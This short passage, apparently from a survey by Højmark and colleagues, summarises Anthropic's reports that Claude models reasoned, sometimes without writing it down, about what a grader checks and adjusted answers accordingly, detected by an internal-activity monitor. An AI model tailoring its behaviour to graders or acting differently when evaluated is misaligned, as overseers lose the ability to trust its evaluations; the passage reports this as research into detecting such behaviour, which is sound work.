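Højmark and colleagues also summarise Anthropic's reports on its own training runs. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where it wrote nothing about one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation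 of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.
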